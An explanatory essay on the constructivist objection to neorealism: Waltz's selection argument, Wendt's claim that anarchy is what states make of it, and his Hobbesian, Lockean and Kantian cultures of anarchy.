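# "Anarchy Is What States Make of It": The Constructivist Objection to Selection Among States

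## Why would anarchy force states to compete?

In the study of international politics, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and states trade, sign treaties and keep the peace for decades under it. But a state that is attacked has no equivalent of the police, whom a shopkeeper can call after a robbery and who have both the right and the means to act. When German troops invaded Norway and Belgium in 1940, the two governments had only their own armies and whatever help Britain and France chose to send.

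Realists, who count Thucydides among their forerunners, hold that anarchy makes states compete for power and security. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave this view its most influential modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His theory, neorealism, explains the main patterns of world politics by anarchy and the distribution of power. On this account, states that neglect the competition lose ground or disappear, whatever their leaders want. In 1992 the political scientist Alexander Wendt replied in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" that nothing in anarchy itself obliges states to compete like this. Wendt became the best-known exponent of constructivism, the view that shared ideas help to form states' identities and interests, and so affect their behaviour.

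Constructivists rely on two concepts that play little part in Waltz's theory. The first is the norm, a shared expectation about how a state ought to behave, such as the expectation that a host government protects foreign diplomats. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the UN Security Council called unanimously for the release of the staff, with the Soviet Union voting in favour. Iran still held them for more than a year. Governments on both sides of the Cold War shared the expectation, but none had the authority to enforce it.

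An identity is a state's understanding of what it is in relation to others, for example an enemy, a rival or a friend. French governments regarded Germany as an enemy in 1914 and regard it as a close partner today, though the two countries are still neighbours and still have no army or police force above them.

### Waltz's argument, step by step

John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) reduces the theory to two assumptions. The first is that states are the main actors and have no higher authority above them. The second is that each state's first goal is to survive, in the sense of keeping its sovereignty.

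With no one to enforce promises between states, a state can rely on a promise only as long as the state that made it wants to keep it. Governments also know little about one another. Mearsheimer points out that adversaries have reasons to hide their aims and misrepresent their strength, and that a government often cannot tell beforehand how its own army will fight, let alone another country's. A government may be unable to tell for years whether a neighbour means no harm or is waiting for a chance to attack.

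Under anarchy, each state has to rely on itself for security and treat others' gains as possible threats, which realists call self-help. Allies do not remove this need, because they can defect or lose. Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* uses the alliances of 1914 as an example. Russia could not have stayed out of a war between Germany and France, since a German victory would have been a defeat for Russia too. Germany could not let Austria-Hungary break up, since Germany would then have been alone in the middle of Europe. Neither government could expect anyone to make up for the loss of its partner, so each had to fit its strategy to its partner's aims and fears.

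In this picture, states can end up competing even if each wants only its own safety. The political scientist John Herz described this problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. One state's defensive measures make others less secure and lead them to arm. When a state buys weapons to feel safer, its neighbour can't see the motive and buys weapons too. The first state then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

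Waltz recounts a series of early Cold War moves that resembles a security dilemma. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe. The United States responded with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and the Soviet Union responded with the Cominform, which coordinated communist parties, and the Warsaw Pact. Waltz uses the story to show how promptly two superpowers respond to each other, and does not present it as a pure security dilemma. Whether it was one depends on whether Moscow acted mostly from fear or mostly from ambition, which historians still debate. If Moscow acted mostly from ambition, the Americans had read the situation correctly and there was no tragic misunderstanding.

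Waltz argues that sensible governments seek only an appropriate amount of power, which separates him from earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau, who saw a lust for power in human nature. A state with too little power may invite an attack, and one with too much may frighten other states into arming and combining against it. Sensible governments therefore watch their position relative to others more closely than their absolute wealth, and they are wary of a deal that benefits both sides if it benefits the other side more.

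So far, this describes only how prudent states would act. Waltz relies on two mechanisms to explain why actual states, many of them imprudent, would come to act in roughly the same way.

Waltz calls the first of these competition. States that provide well for their security tend to keep or improve their positions, and the rest "fall by the wayside". A state can fall by the wayside without being destroyed. Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, notes that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of the contest among great powers and survived. Outright elimination has become rare, which matters a great deal for the objection. Waltz replies that rank is at stake even when survival is not, because states with the right traits are more likely to reach the top and stay there.

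The other mechanism is socialization. States come under pressure to conform to practices that have worked for others, and they copy them. Rendall recounts that nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, and that Germans then adopted the idea and built a unified state that eclipsed France. Waltz's example in the 1979 book is Soviet Russia. In their first years in power the Bolsheviks preached world revolution and scorned conventional diplomacy, but by the Genoa conference of 1922 their diplomats were behaving much like those of other states.

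Competition changes which states dominate, while socialization changes how existing states behave, without any of them having to fail. But in Waltz's theory the pressure to imitate comes largely from competition, because governments copy successful states after seeing what happens to unsuccessful ones.

### Firms, houseflies and states

Waltz explains competition among states by comparing them with firms in a market. A firm must make a profit or risk bankruptcy, and a state must see to its security or risk decline and destruction. The pressure comes from many firms or states each looking after itself. No one designs it, and no single firm or state can opt out.

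Rendall traces the comparison to a mid-twentieth-century dispute among economists. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, but evidence was accumulating that they did not, and perhaps could not. Managers often could not calculate their marginal costs and revenues, most decisions involved several people, and many of those people wanted things other than profit.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed to drop the assumption that firms maximize profit and keep most of the conclusions. He treated the economy as a mechanism that selects the firms that actually earn a positive profit, whatever their reasoning. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) opens with a version of his best illustration, in which a crowd of drivers leaves Chicago by many different roads. In Alchian's telling, they choose at random, and only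 one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows this can predict where the traffic will be a day later without knowing anything about the drivers, and might even credit those still moving with foresight they didn't have.

Another economist, Stephen Enke, made the same point with houseflies. He wrote that nobody credits the flies inside a warm house on a cold night with superior judgement, because "flies that are just as clever are dying outside". As Manne and Zywicki (2014) put it in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, markets therefore "adopt" the firms that fit, and economists can go on modelling those firms as if they were rational maximizers.

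Waltz wanted the same result for states. Scholars in the 1970s doubted that governments were rational or even unified actors, and selection let him accept this doubt and keep his theory. Firms may "blunder along", he wrote, and the market will select those that happen to operate intelligently.

The idea that Waltz's argument descends from economics is an inference based on resemblance. Waltz cites neither Alchian nor Enke in the 1979 book, as Rendall acknowledges. Nor does he cite Milton Friedman, who argued along similar lines. Like Waltz, Alchian paired the survival of the better adapted with imitation and warned that his theory could not predict what any single actor would do. The match is close, but it cannot show whether Waltz read these economists or picked up the reasoning second-hand.

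### Why the leaders need not be rational

Waltz's neorealism does not assume that statesmen are calculating, though readers often think it does. Mearsheimer shows that Waltz repeatedly rejected this reading, and quotes him as saying that the theory "requires no assumptions of rationality". Foolish governments are therefore consistent with it. In 416 BC the small island of Melos defied Athens, and the Athenians killed its men and enslaved everyone else. The Melians' defiance is hard to explain with a theory in which states rationally pursue security. Waltz expects only that states this imprudent will tend to suffer for it.

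Mearsheimer, a realist himself, thinks allowing states this freedom weakens Waltz's theory too much. If states often ignore the logic of power, the theory cannot predict what a given state will do. Waltz accepted that and said such predictions need a separate theory of foreign policy. He claimed to explain outcomes, such as the tendency of coalitions to form against an overly powerful state. Mearsheimer answers that the great powers' actions largely produce those outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict the actions is unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably.

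Most later realists, including Mearsheimer, assume instead that states usually reason well about their survival. The argument therefore has two versions. In one, states compete because their leaders understand the danger. In the other, they compete because the states that did not have lost their position. Criticism of one version may not apply to the other. For example, evidence that leaders trust a neighbour and feel secure counts against the first version, but a defender of the second can reply that their states will suffer for that trust later.

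The selection version has its own weakness, which the economist Edith Penrose pointed out for firms in 1952. She objected that nothing guarantees that more firms will form than can survive, so competition need not be fierce enough to leave only the best adapted. Rendall thinks the objection applies more strongly to states. To address it, he proposes that the system selects for influence rather than survival.

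### Does anarchy produce competition or only permit it?

Most statements of the theory conflate a strong claim with a weak one. The strong claim is that anarchy alone produces competition, so any group of states that wish to survive and have no government over them will sooner or later arm and manoeuvre against one another. The weak claim is that anarchy permits competition, because there is no government to stop a state from turning on its neighbours, but whether any state does so depends on something else.

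Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, but Waltz plainly intends a stronger one when he writes that a state of war will exist even "if all states seek only to ensure their own safety". By a state of war he means ongoing suspicion and readiness to fight, since he attributes the outbreak of particular wars to particular causes. Elsewhere in the same article he is more cautious and describes the structure of the system as the setting in which events can set off a clash.

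Suppose a government is deciding whether to arm against a neighbour. Arming costs *c*, an attack on the unarmed country would cause a loss of *L*, and the government puts the chance of such an attack at *p*. If arms would prevent the loss, and nothing else matters, arming is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Anarchy affects *L*, because the loss may be the state itself when no one is obliged to reverse a conquest, but it does not determine *p*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, a government that puts the chance at one in a hundred will arm, and one that puts it at one in ten thousand will not.

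A defender of the strong claim could reply that *L* may be so large that almost any *p* is too high. Intentions can also change faster than a country can build an army, so a low *p* this year offers little reassurance. The defender could add that selection works even if governments misjudge the risk, because those that set *p* too low will lose out and the wary ones will end up the most powerful.

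That last answer needs a further premise, though, because a trusting state suffers only if another state takes advantage of its trust. The comparison with the market is weak here. Customers largely decide which firms succeed, so a badly run bakery loses money whether or not other bakers wish it ill. States have no customers in this sense, and other states decide which of them succeed. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly a state's survival or standing depends on its having a given trait, therefore varies with how those other states are disposed to act.

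Realists and constructivists can both explain why France and Germany have stayed at peace since 1945. Waltz credits the long peace largely to structure, because the Second World War replaced a system of several great powers with one of two, which managed their rivalry more steadily. A constructivist would say that the French and the Germans stopped regarding each other as enemies. The old enmity did not return after the Soviet Union's collapse ended the two-power structure, which favours the constructivist. But American troops and nuclear weapons stayed in Europe, and a realist can credit them for the continued peace.

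In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz granted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. He and his critics disagree about which conditions those are. If anarchy itself forces states to compete, only a world government could remove that pressure. But the pressure could weaken or grow under continued anarchy if it comes from what states believe about one another.

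## Why does Wendt deny that anarchy leads to self-help?

In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), Wendt accepts Waltz's view that states at the time competed with one another and relied on themselves for security, but he disputes Waltz's explanation. He argues that anarchy allows self-help to develop without producing it, and that states live in a self-help world because of how they have treated one another.

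Wendt draws on Waltz's earlier work. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them, and he traced the start of a conflict to human nature or to the domestic politics of particular aggressor states. Wendt objects that Waltz then shifted from saying that war is always possible to saying that it "may at any moment occur". By 1979 Waltz seemed to treat anarchy as sufficient to produce self-help.

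Wendt sets human nature and domestic politics aside for most of the article to meet that later theory on its own terms. He keeps only the theory's two assumptions, anarchy and the wish to survive, and asks whether self-help follows from them. His answer rests on two premises from sociology, that states act toward others according to what those others mean to them and that these meanings arise in interaction.

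### Friends, enemies and warheads

The sociologist Herbert Blumer held that people act towards things and other people according to what these mean to them. Wendt extends this to states. A state treats an enemy differently from a friend, and one cannot tell from anarchy or the distribution of power which states are enemies and which are friends. American military power has a different meaning for Canada than for Cuba, although both countries are close to the United States and much weaker than it.

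Wendt (1995) gave his best-known illustration three years later in *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to Mearsheimer. He wrote that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, so the North Korean weapons in the comparison were hypothetical at the time. Finnemore and Wendt (2024) repeat the comparison in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* and add "and still are!"

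If the number of warheads determined the threat, the United States would worry about Britain a hundred times more than it does about North Korea. A realist who gets American policy right must therefore be using information about relationships as well as weapons. Some realists do this openly. Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats rather than against power as such, and he counted aggressive intentions as part of what makes a state threatening. Wendt regards additions like this as a concession because Waltz's definition of structure doesn't include friendship or intentions.

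Realists have a better answer, which is to grant that friendship matters and explain the friendship by power. In 1930, American officers still had a contingency plan for war with the British Empire. The two countries then faced a common enemy, first Germany and later the Soviet Union, and on this view their friendship followed. Wendt says realists ought to attempt this kind of reply, which traces shared understandings back to material conditions. The warhead comparison cannot rule out the reply, because the comparison concerns the effect of a friendship and not its origin.

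Wendt also makes a more ambitious claim, that a state's identity is the basis of its interests. Professors have an interest in teaching, research and going on leave only because of their role. He thought the United States and the former Soviet Union were unsure of their interests in 1992 because neither could still define itself by its hostility to the other. If he is right, a theory of world politics has to explain how states came to care about relative power rather than assume that they do.

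### Ego and Alter

The other premise, about where meanings come from, rests on a thought experiment. Two actors, whom Wendt calls Ego and Alter, meet for the first time. Each wants to survive and has some material strength, but neither has an inborn or domestic drive for power, glory or conquest.

Ego makes a gesture, such as an advance, a retreat, a show of weapons or an attack. Alter cannot see the intention behind it, so it has to infer one from what it can observe, including the direction and size of the movement, and from what it would itself mean by such behaviour. Alter then responds, and Ego has to interpret the response in turn. Each exchange adds to what the two expect of each other, and after enough exchanges they hold fairly stable ideas of each other and of themselves. If they have met threats with threats, each has learned to regard the other as dangerous and itself as a state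 that must look out for itself. They would have learned different ideas if they had respected each other's safety.

A realist would advise both sides to assume the worst from the start, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that people inside countries could also make a fatal mistake, and that society would be impossible if they always assumed the worst. In 1995 he wrote that "possibility is not probability" and gave the example of his own walk to class, which he could not be certain of surviving.

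Wendt applies the same reasoning to visitors from another planet. Before the visitors do anything, he argues, anarchy gives no basis for estimating how dangerous they are. People would fight if the visitors arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but would probably try to reassure them in return if one ship came with what seemed to be a message of peace.

But a danger may be large even when no one knows its size. A cautious government might arm until it knows more, and Wendt expects people to be "highly alert" when the aliens appear. He replies that putting forces on alert, or striking first, could immediately make an enemy of a powerful visitor that meant no harm. Both trust and suspicion are risky at a first meeting, so Ego and Alter cannot decide what to do from fear of error alone.

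Learning by interaction also takes time, and a state may be destroyed before it learns. Wendt mentions Montezuma as someone who suffered for falsely believing that the Spanish were gods. Historians now doubt that he believed this, but the Aztec capital did fall less than two years after he received Cortés there. Alter can judge a visitor only by its gestures, and a visitor with hostile plans has good reason to make a friendly one first.

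The thought experiment is also hard to reconcile with Wendt's claim that actors have no conception of self before they interact with someone else, because Alter interprets Ego's gesture partly by asking what it would mean if it made the same gesture. Alter could draw on what it has learned at home, but Wendt has set domestic politics aside. Real states that met for the first time brought religions, military habits and memories of other neighbours with them. Wendt remarks in a footnote that a systematic study of such first contacts would be interesting, but he does not attempt one.

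### Self-help as an institution

Wendt concludes from the two premises that self-help is an institution, meaning a fairly stable set of identities and interests that depends on what actors collectively believe. By this definition, two enemies who each expect the other to attack share an institution, even though the word usually suggests cooperation. They experience it as a hard fact, but it would disappear if both stopped acting on it. The security dilemma is also an institution, because one state's defences alarm another only after a history of distrust.

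Wendt places systems of states on a scale according to how states regard one another's security. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each is indifferent to the others' security and pursues its own absolute gains. He classes both as self-help because every state looks after itself. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all, so the system is no longer self-help. All three systems lack a government above states, so anarchy cannot explain why states are in one and not another. Wendt later developed this scale into three cultures of anarchy.

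This argument is strongest as a point of logic. The story of Ego and Alter shows that an anarchy without self-help is conceivable, so self-help is not part of what anarchy means. Wendt grants that whether anarchy tends to cause self-help is ultimately an empirical question. He also concedes, importantly for any theory of selection, that conditions at a first meeting might allow only self-regarding states to survive. Neorealists would then be justified in treating self-interest as fixed, even if states had originally learned it. The story of Ego and Alter cannot rule this out, because it concerns what two states would come to believe about each other. Wendt addresses the danger separately, when he considers what a single aggressor state would do to the rest.

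Wendt also does not think that states can leave a self-help system whenever they like. Once it exists, the system rewards competition and punishes altruism, and if the punishment is severe enough, states that behave differently will not survive. Governments also have commitments to allies and voters that tie them to an established role. Wendt thought the United States would defend its identity as leader of an anticommunist crusade more stubbornly than its identity as a promoter of human rights. Waltz's mechanisms, competition and socialization, can therefore operate much as Waltz described. Wendt objects that Waltz assumed a self-help system when he described them, and then attributed their effects to anarchy.

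As Wendt himself points out, a war therefore does not refute his view any more than a peace refutes Waltz's. He accepts Mearsheimer's basic assumptions about states but predicts neither peace nor war from them alone. This makes his position hard to refute by counterexample, but also hard to test until someone specifies which identities states hold and what would change them.

### An example with numbers

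A small game can show how much depends on the way states regard each other. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Wendt. He does note that choice theorists might express his idea as "interdependent utilities", meaning that one actor's satisfaction depends partly on how another fares.

Two states each choose between restraint and attack. Each receives 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each state values an outcome at its own payoff plus *w* times the other's, so *w* measures how much it cares about the other. An egoist has a *w* of zero, a friend has a positive *w*, and an enemy has a negative *w* because it gains satisfaction from the other's losses. One state then values the outcomes as follows.

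| Its own choice | The other shows restraint | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 + 4*w* | 5*w* |
| Attack | 5 | 2 + 2*w* |

Restraint is better against a restrained neighbour when 4 + 4*w* > 5, that is, when *w* > 1/4. Against an attacker, it is better when 5*w* > 2 + 2*w*, that is, when *w* > 2/3.

Below 1/4, then, attacking is always the better choice. Two egoists both attack and receive 2 each, although they could have received 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the world Waltz describes.

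When *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, a state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *w* is 1/2, mutual restraint is worth 6 and attacking a restrained neighbour is worth 5, so a state that trusts its neighbour holds back. If it expects an attack, it does better to fight, which is worth 3, than to show restraint, which is worth 2.5. It should show restraint if it thinks the chance that its neighbour will do so is above one in three. A state with a *w* of 0.3 needs to be about 85 per cent sure. Two pairs of states with the same weapons and feelings can therefore end up in peace or in war, depending on what they have learned to expect.

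When *w* is above 2/3, restraint is always better, even against an attacker. This kind of friendship is risky, because a state with a *w* of 0.8 would hold back while an egoist attacked it, and would receive nothing while the egoist received 5. If survival depends on the payoffs themselves, such states do well among one another but badly among egoists.

A negative *w* makes matters worse than egoism does. For an egoist, attacking a restrained neighbour is worth 1 more than leaving it alone, and for a state with a *w* of minus 1/2 it is worth 3 more. At minus 1, a state cares only about the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so it values mutual restraint and mutual attack equally, at zero.

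Nobody enforces agreements at any value of *w*, so anarchy is the same throughout. But the example takes *w* as given, and Wendt's second premise is that dealings between states change it.

### Could egoists learn to cooperate?

Many scholars who doubt Waltz's pessimism think states can cooperate without caring about one another. Michael Taylor (1976) and Robert Axelrod (1984) showed that egoists can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again. Each can play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

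In the example above, an egoist who attacks a tit-for-tat player and keeps attacking gains 1 in the opening round, because it receives 5 instead of 4. It then loses 2 in every later round, because it receives 2 instead of 4. If each round has more than a one in three chance of leading to another, the expected losses outweigh the gain, and the egoist does better by not attacking. The states still have no government above them and still care only about themselves. On this rationalist view, the Ego and Alter story is correct, but expectations about behaviour are enough to explain it, without any appeal to identity.

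Wendt accepts that Taylor and Axelrod's story resembles his own, since both involve gestures, responses and gradually more stable expectations. He also notes that the prospect of future benefits turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. The states above with a *w* of 1/2 are in this situation. But he thinks the rationalists overlook that the players themselves may change, because they treat the players' interests as settled before the game and fixed throughout it. Wendt thinks that states which cooperate for long enough come to see themselves as partners and to value the norms they share. Axelrod had acknowledged that people may internalize norms, but according to Wendt this cannot be derived from a theory that holds interests fixed.

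The two accounts make different predictions when circumstances change. Egoists should go back to attacking if their chance of meeting again falls below one in three, while states that have come to care about each other can continue to show restraint. Wendt's test case was Western Europe after the Cold War. If its governments had cooperated only for egoistic reasons, the loss of the Soviet threat and the rise of Germany might lead them to abandon their institutions. If four decades of cooperation had given them a European identity, they would resist doing so. They kept the institutions, and in 1999 eleven of them adopted a common currency. This counts against the prediction that the institutions would collapse, but a defender of the egoist account can reply that trade was still profitable. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because interests are hard to observe separately from the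 behaviour they are supposed to explain.

Wendt admits that this route to cooperation is slow and requires that the states not already see each other as enemies. The payoffs support him, because repetition deters attack less well the more hostile the states are. At a *w* of minus 1/2, a state gains 3 from the opening attack and loses only 1 in each later round, so the chance of another round must be at least three in four for tit-for-tat to deter the attack. At minus 1, no amount of repetition is enough.

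### Can a state be treated as a person?

Wendt's argument borrows from theories about how people acquire a sense of self, but a state is not a person. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without approval from Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers had to decide what Khrushchev meant by an attack he had not ordered, so in Wendt's terms, Alter was interpreting a gesture that Ego had not made.

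Wendt addressed the analogy between states and persons in a 1992 footnote. He observed that realists and their liberal critics already treated states as if they were persons, and said he was arguing with them on their own terms. He added that states are groups of individuals whose practices lead them to treat one another's states as having interests and fears. He called the analogy "merely suggestive" and said that a full theory would need the social psychology of groups.

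In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) later defended the much bolder view that states really are persons in at least one sense, because they have intentions that do not reduce to those of their individual members. Most scholars of international relations, he writes, will say if pressed that the state as a person is a useful fiction. But theories that attribute beliefs and purposes to states help people make sense of world politics, and he argues that this would be a miracle if those theories referred to nothing real. He stops short of calling states conscious, because he thinks that as long as one believes reality is ultimately physical, a state can at most resemble a beehive.

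The appeal to a miracle is weaker here than in physics, where philosophers use it to defend belief in atoms. Atomic theory makes precise predictions, while scholars still dispute how well any theory of international politics works. A fiction can also be useful because it simplifies. For example, people say that the sun rises because it is convenient, without concluding that the sun moves around the earth.

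Critics have objected to the description of states as well as to the inference. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, a 2005 reply to Wendt, expresses doubt that any actual state is the perfect corporate agent he has in mind, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The dispute continued in June 2026, when the British International Studies Association (BISA) devoted two conference panels to it. BISA's *The state, personified* (2026) says that the idea of states as unitary, rational actors is central to the discipline, but that the idea of states as persons with feelings and experiences is still controversial.

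*Moral Agents, 'Living Machines', but Not People* (2026), a paper for that conference, separates agency from personhood, which Wendt had joined. It credits him with showing that a state can be an agent in more than a metaphorical sense, but criticizes the slogan "states are people too" for encouraging scholars to defend state agency by arguing that states closely resemble individual humans, even in having consciousness. The paper instead distinguishes human agents, institutional agents such as states, and synthetic agents such as AI-run machines. On this view, an institution can act and bear moral responsibility without being like a person.

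Wendt's case against Waltz survives this criticism because it requires only that states be agents, in the sense that they form expectations, keep them for some time and revise them in response to what others do. Foreign ministries, archives, military doctrine and public memory together enable a state to do this, though imperfectly. Waltz can hardly object to treating states as agents, since he too describes them as fearing, imitating and competing.

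Treating states as groups creates a more serious problem for Wendt. In experiments around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asked them to allocate money. The boys favoured their own group, and often accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other. The groups had no history of conflict and nothing to fear. In the example's terms, their *w* towards each other seems to have started below zero. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer used such findings in 1995 to argue that groups under anarchy will tend towards self-help without first learning it from bad experience. Dividing small sums of money is very different from deciding on war, but Wendt still called Mercer's argument a good one. He replied that interdependence and a growing common identity sometimes overcome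 the tendency.

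## What are the Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian cultures of anarchy?

Wendt (1999) developed his scale into three cultures of anarchy, which are sets of shared expectations about violence among states. In a Hobbesian culture states regard one another as enemies, in a Lockean culture as rivals, and in a Kantian culture as friends. He adapted the names, which are metaphors, from the British scholar Martin Wight, without claiming to follow Wight closely.

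Wendt set out the three cultures in *Social Theory of International Politics*. The political scientist Steve Smith (2000) notes in *Wendt's world* that the book's title deliberately echoes Waltz's. In the book, Wendt uses "self-help" more narrowly than he did in 1992, applying it in its full sense only to the Hobbesian culture, because rivals and friends can count on at least some restraint from one another.

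A culture, like an institution in Wendt's earlier account, can consist of shared hostility. A role such as "enemy" is more than one leader's opinion. Wendt compares it to the American presidency, which continues as presidents and their views change. Once enough states treat one another as enemies, governments start to expect enmity from every state, even those they know little about.

### Enemies

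An enemy, in Wendt's sense, does not recognise the other state's right to exist as a free state, and so sets no limit on its own violence. It stops short of conquest only when it is too weak or a stronger power restrains it. The ordinary sense of "enemy" is broader and would include Britain and Argentina when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Neither was trying to abolish the other, so in Wendt's terms they were rivals.

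Believing that someone is an enemy has effects whether or not the belief is true. The Nazis really did threaten the existence of the Jews. The Jewish threat they claimed to see was imaginary, but they still acted on it.

A government that faces an enemy has reason to plan for the worst and give little weight to the distant future. It takes the enemy's intentions as known, so it watches the balance of forces and expects an attack as soon as the enemy could win. It arms, distrusts conciliatory gestures, and strikes first if war seems certain and attack has the advantage. It may try to conquer the enemy although it would rather be left alone, which makes the security dilemma especially severe.

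Wendt derives four tendencies from the Hobbesian culture. Unlimited war is always possible and often happens. Stronger states absorb those that are weak or badly organised for war, so the system comes to have fewer, larger states. The remaining strong states try to balance one another, but their balances are fragile because no state holds back when it has the advantage. Neutrality seldom works unless geography protects the neutral state, as it did Switzerland in the Second World War.

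Waltz also expects competition to make the surviving states alike, but Wendt points out that Waltz does not predict a high death rate among weak states. Much of history seems to fit the Hobbesian description. Wendt cites one estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and about 200 at the end of the twentieth century.

### Rivals

Rivals expect each other to respect sovereignty, including the right to exist and to hold some territory, but they do not expect peace. A rival may use force over a trade route or a border, but it does not try to abolish the other state. Wendt thinks the modern states system, which began in Europe, has been mostly Lockean for about three centuries.

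The right to sovereignty depends on other states' restraint. The United States could defend its independence even if nobody recognised it, but Monaco could not hold off France. Monaco remains sovereign because France and other states treat it as sovereign. A Lockean world is therefore only partly a self-help world. Wendt adds that states tend to forget how much they depend on recognition. They see sovereignty as something they won by their own efforts and must guard jealously, so self-reliance looks like their natural condition.

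Rivals can take a longer view than enemies. A government that does not fear for its country's existence can plan for what is likely instead of for the worst case, accept a deal that benefits the other side more, and rely more on allies. It still needs an army, because others might use force to settle a dispute.

War in a Lockean culture is legitimate but limited, in the sense that states survive it even though a great many people may die. The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 killed several hundred thousand people, and both states ended it with roughly the border they had started with. When one state does try to annex another, others often join forces to reverse the conquest, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. The membership of the system is therefore stable, and even very weak states tend to last.

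States also balance one another's power. Waltz attributes this to anarchy itself, while Wendt argues that balancing works best among states that recognise one another. A rival that falls behind in power does not risk destruction, so it does not need all the power it can get, and a balance has time to become stable. States also accept neutrality, since a state that has resolved its disputes has no need to join the competition.

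### Friends

Friends observe two rules. They settle their disputes without war or the threat of war, and they fight together if an outsider threatens any of them. Each rule can hold without the other. Two countries may renounce force against each other but remain indifferent to each other's fate. The Soviet Union promised to defend its Warsaw Pact allies but invaded two of them, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

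Friends also expect their relationship to last, which distinguishes them from allies. Allies cooperate because they face a common threat, and they expect to part once it is gone. Each therefore has to consider that its partner's weapons might one day be used against it. Because friends don't expect to part, each can count the others' weapons as an asset.

Wendt sees signs of a Kantian culture among the North Atlantic states since the Second World War. He observes that the United States did not consider using force in its disputes with Canada over fishing, trade and the environment, although it was far stronger. Military power is of little use in disputes between friends, so they rely on negotiation, courts and economic pressure.

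A group of friends tends to become what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a security community, whose members are confident they will not fight one another. Towards outsiders, it tends to practise collective security, in which all members respond to an attack on one, including members the attacker does not threaten. Friendship in this sense covers only security, and friends can still argue about who pays for the common defence.

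### Force, self-interest and legitimacy

States may follow the rules of any of these cultures for different reasons. Wendt distinguishes three degrees of internalization, or how deeply a state accepts a norm. They resemble drivers' reasons for stopping at a red light. One driver stops because a police car is right behind her. Another stops because a fine or a collision would be worse than losing a minute. A third stops because she thinks drivers ought to, and she would do so even with no police car behind her and no fine.

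Wendt calls these degrees force, price and legitimacy. Only legitimacy changes a state's interests. A state that complies because of a threat or a benefit keeps its earlier interests and will break the norm when the threat or benefit is gone. He associates force with realism, self-interest with liberal theories of institutions, and legitimacy with constructivism, but he thinks each theory may be right about different cases. States can comply with each of the three cultures for any of the three reasons, which makes nine combinations.

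| Why states comply | Hobbesian: enemies | Lockean: rivals | Kantian: friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Cold War superpowers come to need each other as enemies, as some scholars argue | The United States leaves the Bahamas alone | NATO members count one another's security as their own |
| Self-interest | A state conquers a neighbour before a competitor can | European princes find it useful to let each ruler choose his land's religion | States help one another for as long as it pays |
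| Force | Napoleon and Hitler drive other states into unlimited war | A coalition expels Iraq from Kuwait | States keep the peace because nuclear weapons make war too costly |

The Hobbesian and Kantian entries for self-interest, and the Kantian entry for force, are situations that Wendt describes without naming a state, rather than historical cases. He says only that NATO seems to have changed from an alliance into a system of collective security that its members expect to be permanent, so its place in the top row is an inference. The example of the princes comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast's argument about the Peace of Augsburg of 1555. After the peace, forcing a prince to become Catholic counted as a violation of his rights, and a clear rule like this can help even selfish rulers coordinate.

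Wendt thinks all nine combinations in the grid are possible, since states may fight over ideas they hold dear and keep the peace out of fear. Scholars often assume that states fight because of power and cooperate because of ideas, which covers only the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A drawback of distinguishing all nine is that combinations within one column can look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires a change of circumstances, like the one in Western Europe after the Cold War, or evidence of which options leaders considered.

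### Why doesn't the United States conquer the Bahamas?

Wendt uses the Bahamas to separate the three reasons. The country has a few hundred thousand people and no army, and its nearest islands lie about 80 kilometres from Florida. Force is a poor explanation for why the United States does not invade, since probably no state could stop it. The United States also shows no sign of wanting to invade, and nobody can coerce a state into refraining from something it does not want to do. Force may have been a better explanation before 1973, when the islands still belonged to Britain.

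Self-interest seems a more promising explanation. Conquest would damage the American reputation for obeying the law, and the United States already gets most of the benefits through trade and investment. Wendt grants that both points are probably true, but he doubts that American officials have ever made this calculation, and if they have not, it cannot explain what they do. He also argues that what counts as profit depends on what a state values. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan thought conquest was profitable, at least at first, and so did the United States when it conquered the Native Americans.

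He concludes that the United States regards the Bahamas as having a right to exist, and has accepted this norm so fully that it doesn't think of conquest as an option.

The absence of calculation is weak evidence for this. People rarely ask whether to rob the house next door. Some think robbery is wrong, and others may never have had a reason to consider it. Officials could likewise ignore the option of conquering the Bahamas out of habit, because the answer has been obvious for so long. Wendt treats the turning of old practices into habits as a way norms take deeper hold, but a habit can last without anyone approving of it. A case where conquest would be easy and very profitable would be a better test, and the Bahamas is not such a case.

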